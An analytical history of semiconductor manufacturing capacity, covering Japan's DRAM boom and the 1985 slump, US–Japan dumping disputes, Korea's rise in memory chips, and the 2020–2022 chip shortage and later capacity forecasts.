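Japan's share of all DRAM rose because its companies were first with each new generation. They made over 90% of the world's 256K chips in 1983 and 1984, so their overall share increased as customers moved from 64K to 256K, even though competitors were gaining share in both products.

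The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts Japan's share of all DRAM at 80% in 1987. That looks high beside Flamm's figures for the same year, which are 57% for 64K chips, 66% for 256K and 88% for the new 1-megabit (1M) chip. These would average 80% only if the 1M chip already dominated sales, but the museum attributes the 80% mainly to 256K chips. The shares for 1986 (67%, 82% and 99%) fit better, so Japan's share may have peaked that year instead.

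Gains in market share can explain only a small part of the growth. If Japan's share of all DRAM had doubled from 40% in 1979 to 80% in 1987, this would have added 9% a year to Japanese output. A country that already has 80% of the market can raise its output by at most another quarter by taking share from others. The growth of the 1980s therefore depended on a world market that was expanding very quickly.

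### The slump of 1985

Demand was strong when the companies made their largest investments. Japanese DRAM prices had risen sharply by mid-1983, and buyers faced shortages. Japanese demand for semiconductors was 50% higher in 1984 than in 1983, helped by video recorders, video games and a new generation of personal computers.

In October 1984, as American demand weakened, Micron announced a sharp cut in the price of its 64K chip. Japanese and American competitors soon followed, and prices kept falling into 1985. Investment analyst John Laszlo of Hambrecht & Quist wrote in January 1985 that Japan already had excess capacity, but he expected Japanese capital spending to rise by another 25% or more that year.

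According to Flamm, a new fab took 12 to 18 months to become operational, and correcting its processes could take another six months to a year. Many of the 18 lines for 6-inch wafers would therefore have opened during the slump. Dataquest's *1985-1986 JSIS Newsletter Index* (1987) lists an October 1985 issue headed "1984 Construction Boom Creates Over-Capacity". In December, under the heading "The Gloom Deepens", the firm lowered its forecast of Japanese capital spending for 1986. The four firms cut their investment by 39% in 1985 and then by more than half in 1986.

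American producers suffered more. DRAM output in American plants fell by 36% in 1985, from 368 million chips to 235 million, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. The Commission withheld most capacity figures to protect companies' secrets. The figures it published probably cover the producers that also packaged their chips in the United States. These producers' capacity rose from 27.9 million DRAM chips in 1983 to 65.8 million in 1984 and 149.1 million in 1985, but the share they used fell from 94.8% in 1984 to 54.9% in 1985.

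That is a 5.3-fold increase in capacity in two years, faster than in any Japanese data series for the period. It started from a very small base, since American plants made 345 million DRAM chips in 1983. It shows that companies outside Japan also built capacity for demand that did not arrive.

Several large American companies gave up DRAM. Advanced Micro Devices stopped production in May 1985. Intel announced its withdrawal in October, the same month United Technologies closed its subsidiary Mostek. Motorola also stopped making DRAM.

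### The dumping cases and the 1986 agreement

Under American law, a foreign company dumps a product when it sells it in the United States for less than "fair value". The Department of Commerce decides whether this has happened and calculates the margin, which is how far the price falls below fair value. The International Trade Commission decides whether the imports have harmed an American industry. If Commerce finds dumping and the Commission finds harm, importers must pay a duty equal to the margin.

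Micron filed an antidumping petition against Japanese 64K chips in June 1985. The Commerce Department found an average dumping margin of 20.75% for the first half of that year, with company margins ranging from 11.87% for Hitachi to 35.34% for Oki. In 1986 four of the six members of the U.S. International Trade Commission found that the imports had injured American producers. Commerce had meanwhile opened a second case, on chips of 256K and above, the first antidumping case it had ever started without a petition. In January 1986 the Commission's *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors of 256 Kilobits and Above from Japan* found a reasonable indication of injury or a threat of it. Commerce later put the preliminary margin at 39.68%.

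The way Commerce calculated fair value made findings of dumping likely in a slump. When too many sales in Japan were below cost, it replaced the Japanese price with a "constructed value", which was the cost of materials and fabrication, plus at least 10% for general expenses, and then a profit of at least 8%. A chip that cost $2.00 to make had a constructed value of at least $2.00 × 1.10 × 1.08 = $2.38, before packing costs. A company that sold it for $2.20, which covered production and general expenses but left no profit, would be dumping.

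The United States suspended the 256K case and another on a different type of memory chip under the Semiconductor Trade Agreement, which it signed with Japan in September 1986. In return, Japanese companies agreed to respect minimum prices that the Commerce Department set for each company based on its costs, and MITI agreed to monitor export prices. In a secret letter, the Japanese government also accepted that foreign companies should be able to reach a 20% share of the Japanese chip market.

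Enforcing minimum prices in a glut meant restricting supply. According to Flamm, MITI pressed companies to cut DRAM output significantly in the first half of 1987. It also issued guidance on investment in new capacity, reportedly into 1988. The United States imposed tariffs on some Japanese goods in 1987 because it considered the early results inadequate. By early 1988 demand had recovered and DRAM was scarce, and American spot prices (for immediate delivery) roughly quadrupled in a few months.

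It is less certain that MITI's guidance reduced investment. Parsons points out that industry-wide investment was rising during these years. The four firms invested 19% more in 1987 and 66% more in 1988. However, investment by Toshiba, then the largest DRAM producer, hardly rose relative to its output, as one would expect if MITI had restrained DRAM in particular. The figures do not separate DRAM plants from others, so they cannot settle the question.

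Japanese investment had already been falling for more than a year when the two governments signed the agreement, so the agreement did not end the expansion. In May 1985 American negotiators had asked MITI to persuade companies to invest less. MITI refused, but the four firms cut their investment that year anyway, and falling prices are enough to explain why.

### Predatory overbuilding or competitive pricing

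American producers had developed a theory of predatory pricing well before the slump. At a hearing in 1979, Intel's vice chairman, Robert Noyce, warned that Japanese companies would sooner or later recover their losses on memory chips from their customers. From 1982, the American industry argued that Japanese companies were selling below cost to drive competitors out and would then jointly restrict supply and raise prices. Later events seemed to confirm this. Most American producers left the market in 1985, Japanese companies cut output together, and prices soared in 1988.

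The staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition authority, disagreed. Their *Prehearing Brief on the Final Antidumping Determination* (1986) argues that 256K DRAM prices in Japan were probably competitive even if they were below average cost in late 1985. Prices normally fall below average cost in a recession, because a company that has already built its fab loses less by running it than by leaving it idle. And when a product is new, selling more of it now reduces later costs. If a chip costs $5 to make and the experience gained from making it saves $1.50 on future chips, selling it for $4 is profitable.

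The brief also examined whether predation could have worked. A predator must later be able to raise prices without attracting new competitors, which requires either one dominant company or a small group able to act together. The staff found neither. Producers in Japan were expanding and new ones were entering, whereas predation should have driven the weaker ones out. A group of predators would also have needed a way to share the losses, divide the later profits and punish members who cheated.

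Production data support the staff on this point. By the measure of concentration Flamm uses, world output of 256K chips in 1985 was about as concentrated as a market of six equal-sized companies, and output of 64K chips was about as concentrated as a market of eleven. South Korean companies, which overtook the Japanese in the 1990s, made 17% of the world's 64K chips by 1987.

Flamm reached a similar conclusion about pricing by modelling the life of a 1M DRAM, from launch to obsolescence, in a market where costs fall with experience and capacity is fixed early on. Prices in the model fell below both average and marginal cost for part of the chip's life, even though no company behaved strategically. A rule against selling below cost will therefore penalise some ordinary competition. Anne Brunsdale, one of the two dissenting commissioners in the 64K case, also argued that accounting losses were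 normal at some stages of a memory chip's life.

The timing of the output cuts matters because supporters of the predation theory treated them as its second stage. Flamm found that successful restraint before 1986 came only after political pressure. NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu tried to freeze production on their own in September 1981, when 64K prices were collapsing, but the attempt failed after Oki and Mitsubishi increased theirs. The 1985 cuts began after a leading politician in Japan's ruling party urged companies in July to restrain exports. Most of the American withdrawals came after the first cuts, so the cuts were not a response to competitors disappearing.

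Flamm accepted that a cartel was a danger. In 1989 and early 1990, after the Japanese government had given up formal production controls, Japanese companies reduced output while prices were still well above the American minimums. One participant told him of informal meetings at which managers had figures for each other's capacity and output. But this happened after the 1986 agreement had led the government to collect such data and encourage restraint, so it is weak evidence of a plan to monopolise the market in 1983 or 1984.

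The investment figures also fit competition better than predation. Japanese companies expanded when demand was strong and prices were rising, and cut back within a year of the price collapse, while American competitors were leaving the market. Companies trying to monopolise it should have been more willing to keep building at that point. Government research support and the resources of the electronics groups helped Japanese companies expand, but ordinary demand seems able to explain most of the boom.

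Even so, demand might not have sustained the same rate for much longer. The four firms' investment grew 5.9-fold between 1980 and 1984, while the value of the chips they produced grew only threefold. The rest of the increase came from the firms spending a larger share of that value on new plant, 30% in 1984 compared with 15% in 1980. Without that change, investment would have grown by 31% a year instead of 56%.

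## Korea's DRAM build-out, 1983–1998

Samsung decided to make DRAM in February 1983, and ten years later it was the world's largest memory-chip producer. Its wafer capacity, measured by area, grew by almost 150% a year between 1982 and 1985, but it started with one small production line. Once the company had a substantial share of the world market, its memory sales probably grew by about a third each year.

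### The first fabs

In the 1970s most chip plants in South Korea packaged chips for foreign companies. Even in 1983, wafer processing accounted for only 4.3% of the country's semiconductor production, according to Kim's *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (1997). Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (later LG), three of the country's large conglomerates, or chaebol, changed this.

Samsung chose DRAM because the market was large, the design was relatively simple, and Japanese companies had shown that latecomers could succeed. It licensed designs for 64K and 256K chips from Micron and had a working 64K chip by November 1983. Its first memory fab, at Suwon, began production in April 1984, fourteen months after the decision to enter DRAM, according to *Korean Semiconductor Industry Analysis* (Tatsuno 1986). The fab cost $125 million and could start 27,000 4-inch wafers a month. In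 1985 Samsung added a line for 20,000 6-inch wafers a month.

Flamm estimates that a new fab normally took fourteen months at the time. The licence saved Samsung the years of development that would otherwise have come first. It was one of more than 20 agreements for technology or production that four Korean chipmakers signed between 1983 and 1985, most of them with American companies.

Hyundai took longer because it had no experience of making chips. It founded its electronics company in February 1983 and started its first line less than two years later, in December 1984. It chose to make static RAM (SRAM), a type of memory that is harder to make than DRAM, and its yields were poor until the end of 1985. Hyundai then switched to DRAM with designs from a small American company, Vitelic, but fewer than 30% of its 256K chips worked. It learned to make the chip properly by producing it for Texas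 Instruments from 1986, and first made a profit in 1988, about three years after the first line started.

LG opened two fabs in autumn 1984 but concentrated on logic chips. It entered the DRAM market only in 1989, with technology from Hitachi.

### Capacity and spending, 1982–1985

Dataquest analyst Tatsuno recorded Samsung's monthly wafer capacity by plant and wafer size, so the figures can be converted to 200mm equivalents.

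| | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung wafer capacity (wpm, all sizes) | 15,000 | 30,000 | 57,000 | 97,000 |
| Samsung wafer capacity (200mm equivalents) | 2,100 | 5,900 | 12,600 | 31,700 |
| Suwon memory fabs only (200mm equivalents) | 0 | 0 | 6,800 | 18,000 |
| Samsung chip capex ($ million) | – | 39 | 164 | 254 |
| Samsung, Hyundai and LG chip capex ($ million) | – | 109 | 336 | 494 |
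| Samsung chip sales ($ million) | 4.8 | 25.9 | 60.0 | 95.0 |

The number of wafers Samsung could start rose 6.5-fold in three years, or 86% a year. Their total area rose faster, 15-fold or 147% a year, because the new lines used larger wafers. Capacity by area grew fastest in 1983, by 178%, but that whole gain came from one additional line for 4-inch wafers.

Korea had the capacity to start 197,000 wafers a month in 1985, nearly half of it at Samsung. That total equals about 70,000 wafers a month in 200mm equivalents, roughly 7% of the monthly capacity that chipmakers worldwide added in 2007 alone. A country starting from almost nothing could therefore multiply its capacity several times over with an amount of equipment that would be a tiny share of today's world total.

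The spending figures are less certain than the capacity figures. Tatsuno's profiles of individual companies give the amounts in the table, but his summary of the industry puts Samsung's spending on facilities at $283 million in 1984 and $268 million in 1985. Samsung's investment in 1985 therefore rose by 55% according to the profiles but fell by 5% according to the summary. The two sets of figures agree better on the total for the three conglomerates over both years, at $830 million and $968 million.

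### Investing through the slump

Samsung's first memory fab opened just before the slump of 1985. Kim reports that a 64K chip sold for about $3 in mid-1984 and $0.30 a year later. Samsung's cumulative losses reached about $250 million by the end of 1986, more than its total chip sales from 1982 to 1985.

An independent chipmaker could hardly have survived investing as heavily as Samsung did. According to Kim, Samsung's investment in 1984 and 1985 was about three times its chip sales, and Tatsuno's two sets of figures give ratios of 2.7 and 3.6. For Japan's four largest chipmakers, the ratio of investment to chip production in 1984 was 0.3.

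The money came from the rest of each conglomerate and from lenders. The Samsung subsidiary that built the fabs, which also made telephone exchanges, earned $7.3 million after tax in 1984 and invested 22 times that amount in chip plants, but it belonged to a group with sales of more than $10 billion. A Korean conglomerate's central office could move money and staff between member companies, and profits from telephone equipment and consumer electronics helped cover losses on chips. Borrowing was even more important. According to Tatsuno, external debt financed more than 90% of the three conglomerates' investment in semiconductors from the start of 1983.

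Korean firms are known for investing while others cut back, and the evidence for this is good for 1985 but weaker for 1986. In 1985, the three conglomerates' investment rose by 47% on one set of Tatsuno's figures and fell by 10% on the other, while the four Japanese firms cut theirs by 39%. For 1986, Tatsuno expected Samsung to reduce its spending on facilities by 58%, since it had finished most of the projects it had begun in 1983. The Japanese firms cut theirs by 52%. Kim writes that Samsung and Hyundai kept adding capacity despite their losses, but they could have done so even with much smaller budgets.

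Having fabs ready may have mattered more than continuing to build them. After the 1986 trade agreement, Japanese companies cut output and DRAM became scarce. Kim cites an estimate that Samsung recovered its previous five years of investment within about a year. Much of this output reached customers under other companies' names. As late as 1988, Korean chipmakers exported about 70% of their products under contracts to supply foreign firms such as IBM and Texas Instruments. According to Burggraaf, they began selling under their own brands on a large scale in the 1990s.

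### Growth from a larger base

There is no consistent yearly series for Korean wafer capacity or capital spending after 1985, so longer-term growth has to be estimated from sales. In 1985 the main Korean producers (Samsung, LG and Korea Electronics) sold $172 million of semiconductors, about 0.7% of world production. For 1994, Kim gives Korean production of $8.5 billion, while the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported an industry forecast of $10.4 billion. Kim's figure may count a somewhat different set of products and plants, but the two figures imply average growth of 54% and 58% a year over the nine years.

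Most of this growth came from Korean firms taking a larger share of the world market. World chip sales rose from $24 billion in 1985 to about $100 billion in 1994, or 17% a year. If Korean firms had kept their 1985 share, their sales would have grown fourfold. On the higher estimate, their sales grew 60-fold, so their share must have risen more than 14-fold. That was possible from a starting share of 0.7%, but a country that already had 10% of the market could not increase its share 14-fold.

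Samsung's share of the memory market followed the same pattern. Kim puts it at almost zero in 1984, 1.4% in 1986, 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993. It quadrupled between 1986 and 1988, then nearly doubled over the next five years. From 1988 to 1993, Samsung's memory sales therefore grew about 13% a year relative to the world market. If the world memory market grew 17% a year, as the market for all chips did between 1985 and 1994, Samsung's memory sales grew about 32% a year.

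| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Starting base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung wafer capacity, by area | 1982–1983 | 178% | 2,100 wpm (200mm equivalents) |
| Samsung wafer capacity, by area | 1982–1985 | 147% | 2,100 wpm (200mm equivalents) |
| Samsung memory fabs, by area | 1984–1985 | 167% | 6,800 wpm (200mm equivalents) |
| Korean firms' chip sales | 1985–1994 | 54–58% | 0.7% of the world market |
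| Samsung's memory sales (estimate) | 1988–1993 | about 32% | 5.6% of the world memory market |

The last row gives the table's only five-year rate, which is also the most useful rate for judging how fast an established producer can expand. It is based on sales, so it is an imperfect measure of capacity.

Korean DRAM makers kept growing despite trade restrictions. In May 1993 American authorities found that dumped Korean DRAM had injured American producers, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *DRAMs of One Megabit and Above From the Republic of Korea* (1996). Samsung rose to first place in memory that same year, according to Shin (2015). Mushkudiani's *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (2000) puts Korean firms' share of the DRAM market at about 40% by 1996, level with that of Japanese firms.

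### Larger wafers and higher yields

Korean firms also gained on their Japanese competitors by moving early to 200mm (8-inch) wafers. VLSI Research's *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry* (2012) explains that Japanese chipmakers began expanding heavily with 150mm (6-inch) fabs in 1991, which left them unable to build 200mm fabs in 1993. Korean companies had waited for the larger size. Japanese firms were also short of money, as bonds from the 1980s fell due and the yen rose.

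The table shows how much capacity a larger wafer size adds. The last column is an estimate for square chips of 100 square millimetres. The number of chips rises more than the wafer's area does because a larger wafer loses a smaller share of its surface to incomplete chips at the edge.

| Change of wafer | Area per wafer | Whole chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100mm to 150mm | 2.25× | 2.5× |
| 150mm to 200mm | 1.78× | 1.9× |
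| 200mm to 300mm | 2.25× | 2.4× |

A 200mm wafer costs more to process than a 150mm one, but many steps treat the whole wafer at once, so the cost rises less than the area. If processing cost 30% more, for example, the cost per unit of area would fall by 27%.

The gain is large but comes only once for each new wafer size. A company that converted all its fabs from 150mm to 200mm over five years, while processing the same number of wafers, would increase its output by area 12% a year. To keep growing after that, it would have to wait for the next wafer size or start more wafers.

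VLSI Research also credits Korean firms with higher yields than Japanese firms by 1993, and attributes the difference to method. Japanese companies tried to prevent defects by building ever cleaner clean rooms, while Korean ones inspected wafers between production steps to find where the defects arose. Kim gives some support for the claim about yields. In 1993 Samsung reportedly achieved yields of more than 80% on the 4M chip, and Hyundai, which had struggled to reach 30% on the 256K chip, said that its own were higher still. However, without Japanese yields for the same chip, we can't tell how large the Korean lead was.

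Choice of equipment may have helped. Korean firms had almost no domestic suppliers and bought nearly all their machines from abroad. Hyundai's research institute told Kim this was an advantage because Hyundai could combine the best American and Japanese tools, whereas Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their usual suppliers.

The gains from higher yields and larger wafers multiply. If a fab raises its yield from 60% to 80% while moving from 150mm to 200mm wafers, each wafer gives 1.33 × 1.9 = 2.5 times as many good chips, even if the chips do not change. Korean firms were also moving to denser chips. Samsung developed a 64M DRAM in 1992, the world's first according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*.

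### State support and the firms' own efforts

These accounts disagree about whether the state or the firms mattered more to Korea's growth, and none estimates how much each contributed. In 1986, Tatsuno described the industry as heavily supported by the government. Kim argues that the conglomerates received no meaningful direct help during their difficult years from 1983 to 1986, and that the government became actively involved only after Samsung had succeeded.

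Under a 1983 plan, the government expected to lend the industry $346 million by 1987. Tatsuno's figures, which are forecasts for 1986 and 1987, add up to total investment of between $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion over the same period. If the government paid out the loans in full, they would have covered roughly a fifth to a quarter of that investment. The subsidy was smaller than the loans because the companies had to repay them. The plan also included tax incentives, whose value is unknown.

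The government's best-known project was the joint development of the 4M DRAM, which started in 1986. Public bodies contributed about $50 million and the three companies about $47 million. The Korean Cultural Center (2026) presents the chip as a joint achievement of the public research institute and the companies, and credits Korean engineers who had returned from the United States. In Kim's account, however, Samsung was already working on the chip and would not share its knowledge, and each firm did its research in its own laboratory. Still, the project rewarded the faster companies with more subsidised credit, and its regular evaluation meetings helped Hyundai and LG learn from Samsung's progress. The companies developed the chip by February 1988, ahead of schedule. Kim thinks Samsung could have done so without the project, but more slowly.

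Earlier industrial policy also helped indirectly. In the 1970s the government gave the conglomerates cheap credit and other privileges in return for exports, and they grew large enough to afford their later losses. Its plans for the chip industry itself achieved little in that decade, according to a history that Mushkudiani quotes. On the whole the evidence favours Kim, because the firms chose the product, found most of the money and bore the losses, though the state's earlier support helped make this possible.

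### The glut of 1996–1998

The shortage of the early 1990s raised Korean firms' profit margins to 30% in 1994. It also left them dependent on memory, which made up 85% of Korean chip production in 1993, compared with 28% of world chip demand. When the worldwide investment boom produced a glut in January 1996, they had few other products to sell.

Demand for DRAM bits nearly doubled in 1997, but supply grew enough to keep prices falling. In October 1997, Dataquest estimated that supply of 16M chips would exceed demand by 8% over the full year, compared with 13% in the first quarter. Output of these chips was still rising, and Dataquest expected it to be 22% higher in the fourth quarter than in the first.

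Korean companies cut production of older chips in 1997. According to Dataquest's *DRAM Supply/Demand Quarterly Statistics* (1998), Samsung, Hyundai and LG together shipped 57 million 4M chips in the first quarter and 33 million in the fourth, a fall of 42%, while the average price of a 4M chip fell from $2.59 to $2.15. The production cuts did little to reduce the total supply of bits, because the companies were moving to 64M chips. A 64M chip holds as many bits as sixteen 4M chips, so 1.5 million of them would have replaced all the bits the Korean firms had cut.

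New producers made the oversupply worse. Taiwanese companies planned large increases in 16M output for 1998, and Micron, by then the largest producer of that chip, kept shrinking it to fit more on each wafer. Korean and Japanese companies had begun making more 64M chips in late 1997, despite an existing surplus, because the surplus of 16M chips was even larger.

The Asian financial crisis reached South Korea in late 1997. Weaker Asian currencies pushed dollar prices for DRAM down further, and Korean producers were reconsidering their investment plans in December and January. Dataquest thought that supply and demand could balance by the end of 1998 if DRAM makers restrained their spending, and that otherwise the glut would continue into 1999.

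The crisis also reduced the number of producers. LG's chip business merged with Hyundai's, leaving two large Korean DRAM makers. Mushkudiani dates the merger to 1998. Samsung was still the world's largest DRAM maker that year, according to *Institutions and knowledge* (2018). In 1999 Korea overtook Japan as the leading country in memory, as Shin notes, although the glut and the financial crisis had interrupted its expansion.

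## The response to the 2020–2022 chip shortage

Between 2020 and 2022 chipmakers had more orders than they could fill, prices were rising, and governments were offering them money to build. They still expanded the world's wafer capacity by less than 9% a year. Wafer starts rose 19% in 2021, but roughly half of that increase came from running existing lines closer to their limit. Samsung could multiply its capacity in the 1980s because it started with one small line, whereas in 2021 a large industry had to grow all at once.

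### Which chips ran short

When people began working from home in 2020, they bought more computers and televisions. Carmakers, whose sales had collapsed, stopped ordering chips. When their sales recovered in 2021, they had too few chips in stock and other buyers had filled the fabs, as Semiconductor Engineering's *200mm shortages may persist for years* describes. Factory fires, winter storms and pandemic closures reduced supply further.

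More than 150 companies answered a US Department of Commerce survey in late 2021. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* summarizes the findings. The scarcest products were microcontrollers (small processors that run car parts, appliances and medical devices), analog chips (which manage power and radio signals) and optoelectronic chips (used in sensors and switches). Chipmakers produce most of these on old nodes. The survey listed 40nm to 250nm for microcontrollers and up to 800nm for analog chips. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the department.

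The median buyer in the survey wanted up to 17% more of these chips in 2021 than in 2019. Wafer starts for all integrated circuits rose 26% over the same two years, according to IC Insights. The comparison is loose because 2019 was a weak year for wafer starts and a finished chip reaches its buyer months after the wafer enters production. But it suggests that there was no general shortage of processed silicon. Fabs with spare capacity often could not make the chips that buyers lacked.

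High prices could not quickly end the shortage, because a new fab takes years to build and equip. Even a company with an empty clean room had to wait for machines. SEMI's *Chipping in for Equipment Suppliers* puts the usual delivery time for fab equipment at three to six months in 2020, ten months in early 2021 and fourteen months in July 2021. A chipmaker that ordered a tool with the usual delivery time that July would have received it in September 2022, when demand for memory chips was already collapsing.

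The shortage itself caused some of the delays, since the machines contain chips. SEMI argued that chipmakers should serve equipment makers first, because a tester built with about 100 programmable chips can test nearly 10 million microcontrollers a year. SEMI had an interest in this argument because it represents the equipment makers. The testing figure also overstates the benefit, since a new tester adds output only if testing limits production, and the companies in the Commerce Department's survey named wafer capacity as the main bottleneck.

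### Where the extra output of 2021 came from

IC Insights' estimates, as tabulated by Evertiq, make it possible to distinguish new capacity from fuller use of existing capacity. They cover only integrated circuits and appear to be in 200mm-equivalent wafers.

| Year | Installed capacity (million wafers a year) | Wafer starts (million a year) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 201.6 | 188.9 | 93.7% |
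| 2019 | 209.8 | 180.0 | 85.8% |
| 2020 | 223.5 | 191.1 | 85.5% |
| 2021 | 242.5 | 227.5 | 93.8% |
| 2022 (forecast) | 263.6 | 245.1 | 93.0% |

Chipmakers started 36.4 million more wafers in 2021 than in 2020. If they had added the same capacity but kept utilisation at its 2020 level of 85.5%, they would have started 242.5 million × 0.855 = 207.3 million wafers, 16.2 million more than in 2020. The remaining 20.2 million, or 55% of the increase, came from higher utilisation.

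The share changes slightly if the calculation begins with utilisation. Running the 2020 lines at 93.8% would have given 223.5 × 0.938 = 209.6 million wafers, an increase of 18.5 million, or 51% of the total increase. The two answers differ because part of the gain came from running the new lines at the higher rate, which required both changes. Capacity grew 1.085-fold and utilisation 1.097-fold, so output grew 1.19-fold.

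The unused capacity dated from the 2019 downturn. Utilisation in 2021 was almost the same as in 2018. From 2018 to 2021, capacity and wafer starts both grew by about 6.4% a year, so the 19% growth in 2021 was mostly a recovery from two slack years on top of fairly normal expansion.

Chipmakers could not repeat the gain, because utilisation was already 93.8% and raising it to 100% would have added only 6.6% to output. IC Insights expected wafer starts to grow by 7.7% in 2022, slightly less than capacity. With capacity growing by 8.5% a year and every line full, wafer starts could have reached at most 1.36 times their 2021 level after three years. Extending the 19% growth rate over the same period would have predicted 1.69 times.

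The size of the utilisation gain depends on how idle fabs were in 2020, and estimates of that differ. The US Department of Commerce cites figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, that put utilisation above 90% from the second quarter of 2020. If that were true of all fabs, fuller use could have contributed much less in 2021, and capacity would have had to grow far faster than the 7.4% SEMI estimated for that year to explain a 19% rise in wafer starts. The association's figures may cover a busier group of fabs than IC Insights' do.

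### Why old lines were hard to expand

Many of the scarce chips came from fabs that process 200mm wafers. An equipment maker quoted by Semiconductor Engineering said foundries had run these fabs at close to 100% of capacity for three or four years before the shortage peaked. They therefore had almost none of the spare capacity that let the industry as a whole raise output in 2021, and needed new lines to produce more.

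Most equipment makers had shifted their attention to 300mm tools in the 2000s, and chipmakers expanding a 200mm fab relied heavily on used machines. By early 2022, fewer than 250 used 200mm tools suitable for refurbishment were on sale worldwide, against demand for 1,500 to 3,000. The estimate comes from SurplusGlobal, a used-equipment dealer that profits when buyers expect scarcity, but several manufacturers described the same shortage. New 200mm tools took a long time to arrive and sometimes cost as much as 300mm ones. Some suppliers converted 300mm machines to take 200mm wafers. The five largest makers of blank silicon wafers had no plans to increase 200mm production.

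TimesLIVE's *Global semiconductor shortage spurs run on vintage chip making tools* (2021) reports that Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker that supplies carmakers, had more orders than it could fill but could not feasibly expand, partly because old chipmaking machines were so scarce.

Chipmakers avoided the problem for some products by moving them to 300mm fabs. But the larger wafers cost more, and many customers did not think that moving an old chip would pay, according to Samuel Wang of the research firm Gartner. A new 200mm fab for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $1 billion on average, SEMI estimated. Its owner would have to recover that from cheap chips over many years, and the shortage might end before the fab opened.

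Companies did spend more on 200mm equipment. They spent between $2 billion and $3 billion a year from 2012 to 2019, and in May 2021 SEMI expected them to spend almost $4 billion that year. A later figure for 2021 was $5.3 billion. Even so, 200mm capacity grew by only about 5% in 2021.

### SEMI's forecasts and their outcomes

SEMI's *Global 200mm Fab Capacity on Pace to Record Growth* (2021) predicted that 200mm capacity would grow by 17% from 2020 through 2024. That is 4.0% a year if the period covers four years, or 3.2% if it covers five. SEMI (2022) raised the forecast to 21% from the start of 2020 to the end of 2024, which is 3.9% a year over five years. SEMI used "record growth" to refer to the level of capacity, and the yearly growth rate was below the world average for all wafer sizes.

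Chipmakers found it easier to expand 300mm capacity because they could buy current machines for it. In October 2022 SEMI (2022) forecast growth of nearly 10% a year from 2022 to 2025. Five months later SEMI (2023) expected a slowdown because demand for memory and logic chips had weakened, and it forecast capacity of 9.6 million wafers a month in 2026. Growth of 10% a year until then would have brought capacity to about 10.1 million.

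The table compares these forecasts with SEMI's later figures. Each row counts wafers of the size named, without conversion.

| Forecast made | Wafer size | Forecast capacity (wpm) | Implied growth per year | Later estimate (wpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 200mm | 6.6 million in 2024 | 3.2–4.0% | about 7.2 million |
| April 2022 | 200mm | 6.9 million at end of 2024 | 3.9% | about 7.2 million |
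| October 2022 | 200mm | over 7 million in 2025 | 4.7% | about 7.7 million |
| September 2023 | 200mm | over 7.7 million in 2026 | 4.5% | 7.9 million (projected) |
| October 2022 | 300mm | 9.2 million in 2025 | nearly 10% | about 9.1 million |
| March 2023 | 300mm | 9.6 million in 2026 | about 8.6% | about 9.7 million (projected) |

Most of the later estimates are inferences from growth rates. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects that 200mm capacity will grow by 3% to 7.9 million in 2026, which implies about 7.7 million in 2025. SEMI's *Global 200mm Fabs to Reach Record High Capacity by 2026* (2023) implies about 6.75 million in 2023. Capacity in 2024 was probably near the midpoint of these two figures, at 7.2 million.

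The 200mm forecasts therefore seem to have been too low, unlike most capacity forecasts. Capacity rose from about 5.7 million in 2020 by 5 to 6% a year until 2025, depending on whether the starting figure refers to the beginning or the end of 2020. Better counting may explain part of the difference between the forecasts and the reported capacity. SEMI tracked just over 300 fabs and lines in 2021 and 348 in 2026, and some of the additions may have already existed in 2021. China contributed more of the growth than any other region.

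SEMI (2025) forecast that 300mm capacity would grow 7% a year from the end of 2024, to 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. Working backwards gives about 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and a projected 9.1 million at the end of 2025, so the 2022 forecast was nearly right despite the slowdown in between. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects another 7% growth in 2026, which would bring capacity close to the 9.6 million forecast in 2023.

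Some of the new capacity arrived after buyers needed it, even though the forecast of the capacity level was accurate. SEMI's totals for 2025 include fabs that companies planned during the shortage, which had ended for most products by 2023.

### The slowdown of 2023

World capacity, counting all wafer sizes, grew by 7.4% in 2021 according to SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Spending Forecast to Reach All-Time High* (2022), and by about 8% in 2022. Growth fell to 5.5% in 2023. SEMI attributes the slowdown to weaker demand and to customers using up chips they had stockpiled.

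Memory makers cut back most. DRAM capacity grew by 2% in 2023, and NAND flash capacity did not grow at all. Analog capacity grew by 11%, and capacity for discrete chips (single components such as power transistors) grew by 10%. Capacity for some of the products that had been scarcest in 2021 thus grew quickly two years later, after the supply of car chips had stabilised. Thirteen 300mm fabs were due to open in 2023, mostly for power transistors, advanced logic and foundry work, and none for memory, according to SEMI's *Despite market weakness, new 300mm fabs still opening in 2023* (2023).

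Other analysts had expected the boom to last longer. In March 2022 Knometa Research forecast capacity growth of 8.7% that year and 8.2% in 2023, and did not expect idle fabs to cause a serious downturn. Shipments of integrated circuits and utilisation then both fell sharply in 2023. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) refers to a utilisation rate of only 69%. Gartner may define utilisation differently from IC Insights, but a rate that low suggests that utilisation had fallen by more than it rose in 2021.

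Knometa's later figures show that its capacity forecasts were too high. Its forecast for 2022 required an addition of 21.1 million wafers of yearly capacity. But in 2024 Knometa still regarded 2021 as the record year, with an addition it had revised to 18.5 million, according to Evertiq's *Record volume of IC wafer capacity coming online in 2025*. Neither 2022 nor 2023 exceeded that amount, so capacity grew by at most about 7.6% in each year. Knometa expected growth of only about 4% in 2024, because companies were delaying new fabs while they filled existing ones.

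### Spending rose much faster than capacity

| Year | Change in industry capex | Growth in world wafer capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +10% | +6.5% |
| 2021 | +35% | +7.4% |
| 2022 | +15% | about +8% |
| 2023 | −10% | +5.5% |
| 2024 (forecasts) | 0% | +6% |

Capex figures are from IC Insights until 2022 and from Gartner afterwards. Capacity growth figures are from IC Insights for 2020 and from SEMI for later years.

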